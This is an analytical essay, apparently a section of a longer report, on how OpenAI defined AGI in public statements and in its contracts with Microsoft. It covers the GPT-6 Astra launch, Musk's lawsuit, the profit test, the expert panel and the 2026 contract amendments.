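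Over the summer, Altman's forecasts became more definite. On the podcast Invest Like the Best, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest model, was near the threshold, according to Long Yue's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He gave a separate timetable for robots, which in two to three years he expected to reach a mass audience as ChatGPT had. In Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, published by TIME on August 26, Altman forecast that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

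Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters at a briefing that he believed AGI had arrived, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model." In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, he is more definite ("I think we're there") but leaves readers to decide for themselves.

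This was a personal opinion. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. When a reporter asked whether he was making a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was leaving the public to decide whether the model was AGI, a decision that OpenAI's corporate structure had once left to its board.

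Journalists couldn't tell which definition he was using. Constantin used OpenAI's 2023 wording, which describes AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) quoted the charter definition. The difference matters because Astra has a stronger claim to AGI under the 2023 wording, which is about intelligence, than under the charter's, which is about work. OpenAI reported that Astra scored about 98 percent on extremely difficult mathematics problems and 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

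Almost all of OpenAI's evidence on work involved using a computer. Astra could lay out a circuit board, format a legal contract and fill in a draft tax return. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If computer work like this is enough for AGI, AGI doesn't require physical work.

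Even if the charter's definition covers only cognitive work, Astra probably did not meet it, since it scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Brockman's claim is easier to defend if he meant general intelligence, as OpenAI described it in 2023.

### A vague concept or a useful one?

The simplest explanation for these shifts is that AGI is a vague concept. Researchers outside OpenAI also disagree about what it means. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, tried Astra and found that it only did things he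 could do himself, but faster. That counts against calling Astra AGI if the term means a creative mind, but much less if it means outperforming people at work, where speed is valuable.

OpenAI was already describing AGI in terms of a continuum in 2023, so Altman didn't invent the idea later to excuse a missed target. That timing is also consistent with the term "AGI" being vague.

The other explanation is that vagueness has been useful to OpenAI. Goldman pointed out in 2024 that the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's license covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI therefore had a reason to avoid committing to a precise definition. It may also have had reason to avoid a word that alarms people. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue more broadly that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build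 it. Siegler regards the term as marketing and partly blames OpenAI for making it so loaded.

The February 2025 footnote shows that the Microsoft contract affected how carefully Altman used the term "AGI", and Brockman's answer in September 2026 suggests that the end of the AGI clause made it easier to use freely. But the contract can't explain everything, because Altman said "we built AGIs" in December 2025, while the agreement with Microsoft still attached consequences to AGI. Marketing doesn't fully explain the record either. The launch of GPT-5 was an obvious opportunity to claim AGI, and Altman used it to play the term down. A critic could answer that GPT-5 wasn't good enough to support the claim, and that may be right. But if both using the term and avoiding it count as marketing, the marketing explanation predicts very little.

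OpenAI's leaders struggled to say whether they had built AGI because the concept is vague. But that doesn't explain why they left their own definition open for eight years, when they could have specified which work counts and how to measure it. They also used the definition selectively. OpenAI quoted it in full to a regulator in May 2025, when it wanted approval for its restructuring, but in December Altman said the company had never defined AGI.

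## What AGI meant in the contracts with Microsoft

For most of the period since 2019, a declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI" technology. The terms that tied Microsoft's rights to AGI became known as the AGI clause. These terms made the definition a commercial matter, because either company might have to persuade a judge that AGI had or hadn't arrived.

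Reuters' column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says that OpenAI had insisted on the limit and that it was "probably an easy concession" for Microsoft at the time. By late 2025 Microsoft had far more to lose, because it had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products.

### The 2019 contract

The 2019 contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost exactly the charter's wording, and it doesn't mention physical work either.

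The only difference is that the charter uses "systems" and the contract uses "a system". If the contract is read literally, a collection of specialized models would not count as AGI, so AGI would be harder to reach. But the change may be only grammatical, and contracts often provide that the singular includes the plural.

A judge interpreting "work" would probably have asked what the companies meant by it when they signed. OpenAI still had a robotics team in 2019, which slightly favors the reading that includes physical work. That reading would also have suited Microsoft, because AGI would come later and so Microsoft's license would last longer.

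OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether the company had reached AGI, according to a company page about its structure cited by Fortune (2024). GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, reports that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. OpenAI could therefore end much of Microsoft's access on its own judgment.

The board would decide when Microsoft's license ended. Microsoft had no seat on it, but it had some informal influence over who did. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, he discussed possible new members by text message with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other Microsoft executives. Nadella turned down one candidate, and Microsoft's chief technology officer gave another a "strong no".

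### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. His *Complaint* (2024), filed in a San Francisco court on February 29, alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. Musk cited GPT-4's exam results: the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE (a graduate admissions test), and 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

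This evidence falls well short of the definition. Musk claimed that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, but the contract required superiority at most economically valuable work. Passing an exam also doesn't show that a system can do the job, since a lawyer has to interview clients and manage a case for months, and a sommelier has to taste and pour the wine. The Microsoft researchers' phrase "yet still incomplete" counts against his claim too. But the definition named no measure of performance, so OpenAI had no agreed figure with which to refute him.

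Musk's argument about who decides was better, because the decision belonged to people with a stake in the answer. He alleged that the board formed after Altman's return was too close to Microsoft and would keep delaying a finding of AGI, which would "always be a day away". *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft had the opposite worry, that OpenAI would declare AGI too early based on one impressive model.

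Siegler thought that if the suit went to trial, a jury would in effect have to define AGI, a prospect he called "wild". Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before it reached trial, and sued again in federal court two months later. OpenAI's *Counterclaims* (2025), filed in the new case, described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", a description that doesn't mention work.

The case that reached a jury in spring 2026 was about a charitable trust, so the jury did not have to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk's lawyers argued that his $38 million in early donations had created the trust and that OpenAI had breached it by turning to profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks,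 The Information reported.

### The profit test

By the time Musk first sued, OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly added a financial condition. In December 2024, The Information used documents that OpenAI had given to investors to describe an undisclosed 2023 agreement. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

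The figure comes from the caps that OpenAI then placed on returns to investors in its for-profit arm. The profit test used the sum of the caps for the earliest investors, including Microsoft. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found in the court files, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining".

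Some news accounts took the $100 billion to be annual profit, which would be a much harder test. A total of $100 billion is large but not extraordinary. The news agency Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the chipmaker Nvidia had earned $65.3 billion in net income in one quarter. At that rate, it would make $100 billion in less than five months.

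Nvidia also shows why profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. It makes most of its money selling data center chips, which nobody considers AGI. An AI company could earn $100 billion from one very good program for designing drugs or placing advertisements. The test doesn't measure physical ability either, since software alone could earn the money, while excellent cleaning robots might earn little profit because cleaning has low margins.

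The test could also miss a real AGI. If OpenAI gave the system away, the company might never show a profit from it. If rivals sold equally good systems, competition would push prices down and most of the benefit would go to customers. OpenAI could argue that the system still had the "ability" to generate the profits, but that would be hard to prove if nobody had earned them.

These objections are strongest if profit was the whole definition, as many commentators assumed. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to wording like the charter's. "Only when" also suggests that profit was necessary but not sufficient. If so, the drug-design program would not count as AGI because it couldn't do most valuable work, and OpenAI and Microsoft would still have had to agree on what "work" covered.

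The case for the profit test is that $100 billion in profits is a much clearer threshold than "most economically valuable work", and courts and accountants know how to deal with profits. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and the industry moved toward triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly tie later payments to whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date.

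But the reported condition was the ability to generate profits, which has to be forecast, rather than profits already earned. Forecasts about OpenAI varied widely. During the 2025 negotiations over its restructuring, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued the company at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. If OpenAI had declared AGI based on expected profits, it and Microsoft could probably each have found a bank to support its position. A test of past profits would have been much easier to apply, but it would have delayed any declaration by years.

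The condition makes most sense as protection for investors. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. The condition meant OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until its systems could at least plausibly pay the investors in full. Otherwise, it could have made the declaration and cut off future models long before Microsoft earned close to the projected return. In late 2024 OpenAI was still losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft had little reason to fear a declaration soon.

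### Nadella's growth benchmark

Nadella suggested a much broader economic measure in 2025. According to Reuters, he dismissed claims of reaching AGI as benchmark gaming and said the real test of success would be whether the world economy grew by 10 percent. It normally grows by about 3 percent a year.

Unlike the profit test, this benchmark would capture the benefits of an AI system that OpenAI gave away, at least where they showed up in output. It also depends on physical work, because houses, food and transport are a large part of what the world produces. Suppose cognitive work accounts for 46 percent of output, the same as its share of US wages, and the rest keeps growing at 3 percent a year. Cognitive output would then have to grow by about 18 percent a year for total output to grow by 10 percent. Capable robots would make it much easier to sustain growth on that scale.

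Nadella's growth benchmark has serious problems as a definition of AGI. Fast growth can have other causes, and China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year for decades without AGI. Growth could also lag far behind the technology if companies adopted it slowly or governments restricted it. The benchmark would have worked especially badly in the Microsoft contract, because no one could tell from a worldwide boom whether OpenAI's systems or Google's had caused it. Nadella was talking about how to judge AI in general, not drafting a contract term, but such a high bar suited Microsoft because its rights depended on AGI not having arrived.

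### The expert panel

Arab News reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) that in June 2025 Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and OpenAI was refusing. According to that report, Microsoft would lose access under the clause to any technology that counted as AGI, but six months earlier a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

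OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to become a public benefit corporation, and a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the change. Microsoft wanted secure access to OpenAI's models. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 let Microsoft use those models even after AGI. This removed the most important consequence of AGI under the contracts, though some others remained.

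| What Microsoft had | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property | AGI |
| Exclusive hosting of the API, the service that lets other software use OpenAI's models | AGI |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Rights to models and products, including models built after AGI | After 2032 |

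The other major change was the panel of independent experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Nolan rightly called this a win for Microsoft, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone. But however capable OpenAI's models became, the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration.

OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI. It paid Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, by Reuters' estimate, and its revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion. Having AGI verified would have saved it roughly $4 billion a year at that level, and more as revenue grew. Microsoft also stood to gain from a declaration. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself but, until AGI was declared, limited the computing power it could use to do so with OpenAI's technology.

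With that much money involved, the choice of experts mattered a lot, but the companies hadn't explained how they would pick them. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* reported that OpenAI declined to give details. The announcement didn't define AGI either. Economists might have weighed jobs by wages, while AI researchers might have preferred tests of reasoning. Nolan described OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive tasks", although the word "cognitive" isn't in the charter. If the panelists had made the same assumption, they would have excluded physical work without debating it.

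On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition. The original profit test may no longer have applied, because the October restructuring replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, and a condition based on the cap would have needed rewriting.

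AGI also appeared in other deals. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. Around the same time, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer making deals that would end when AGI arrived.

### The April 2026 agreement

The companies amended their contract again two months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Business Chief reported the cap under the headline *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

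The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so the end of the AGI clause is an inference. Willison made that inference the same day but qualified it with "as far as I can tell". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, was more definite that the "until AGI" condition was gone.

The October terms support them on nearly every point. AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive license and its exclusive hosting of the API, but the two companies had since ended both. It would also have stopped the revenue payments, which now run to a fixed date. The exception is Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which was due to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI. The April announcement covers neither that access nor the panel, so a declaration of AGI could in principle still have affected it. In September, Brockman told a reporter that AGI no longer triggered anything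 in a contract. This suggests that the condition had also been removed, although his comment is weaker evidence than the contract itself.
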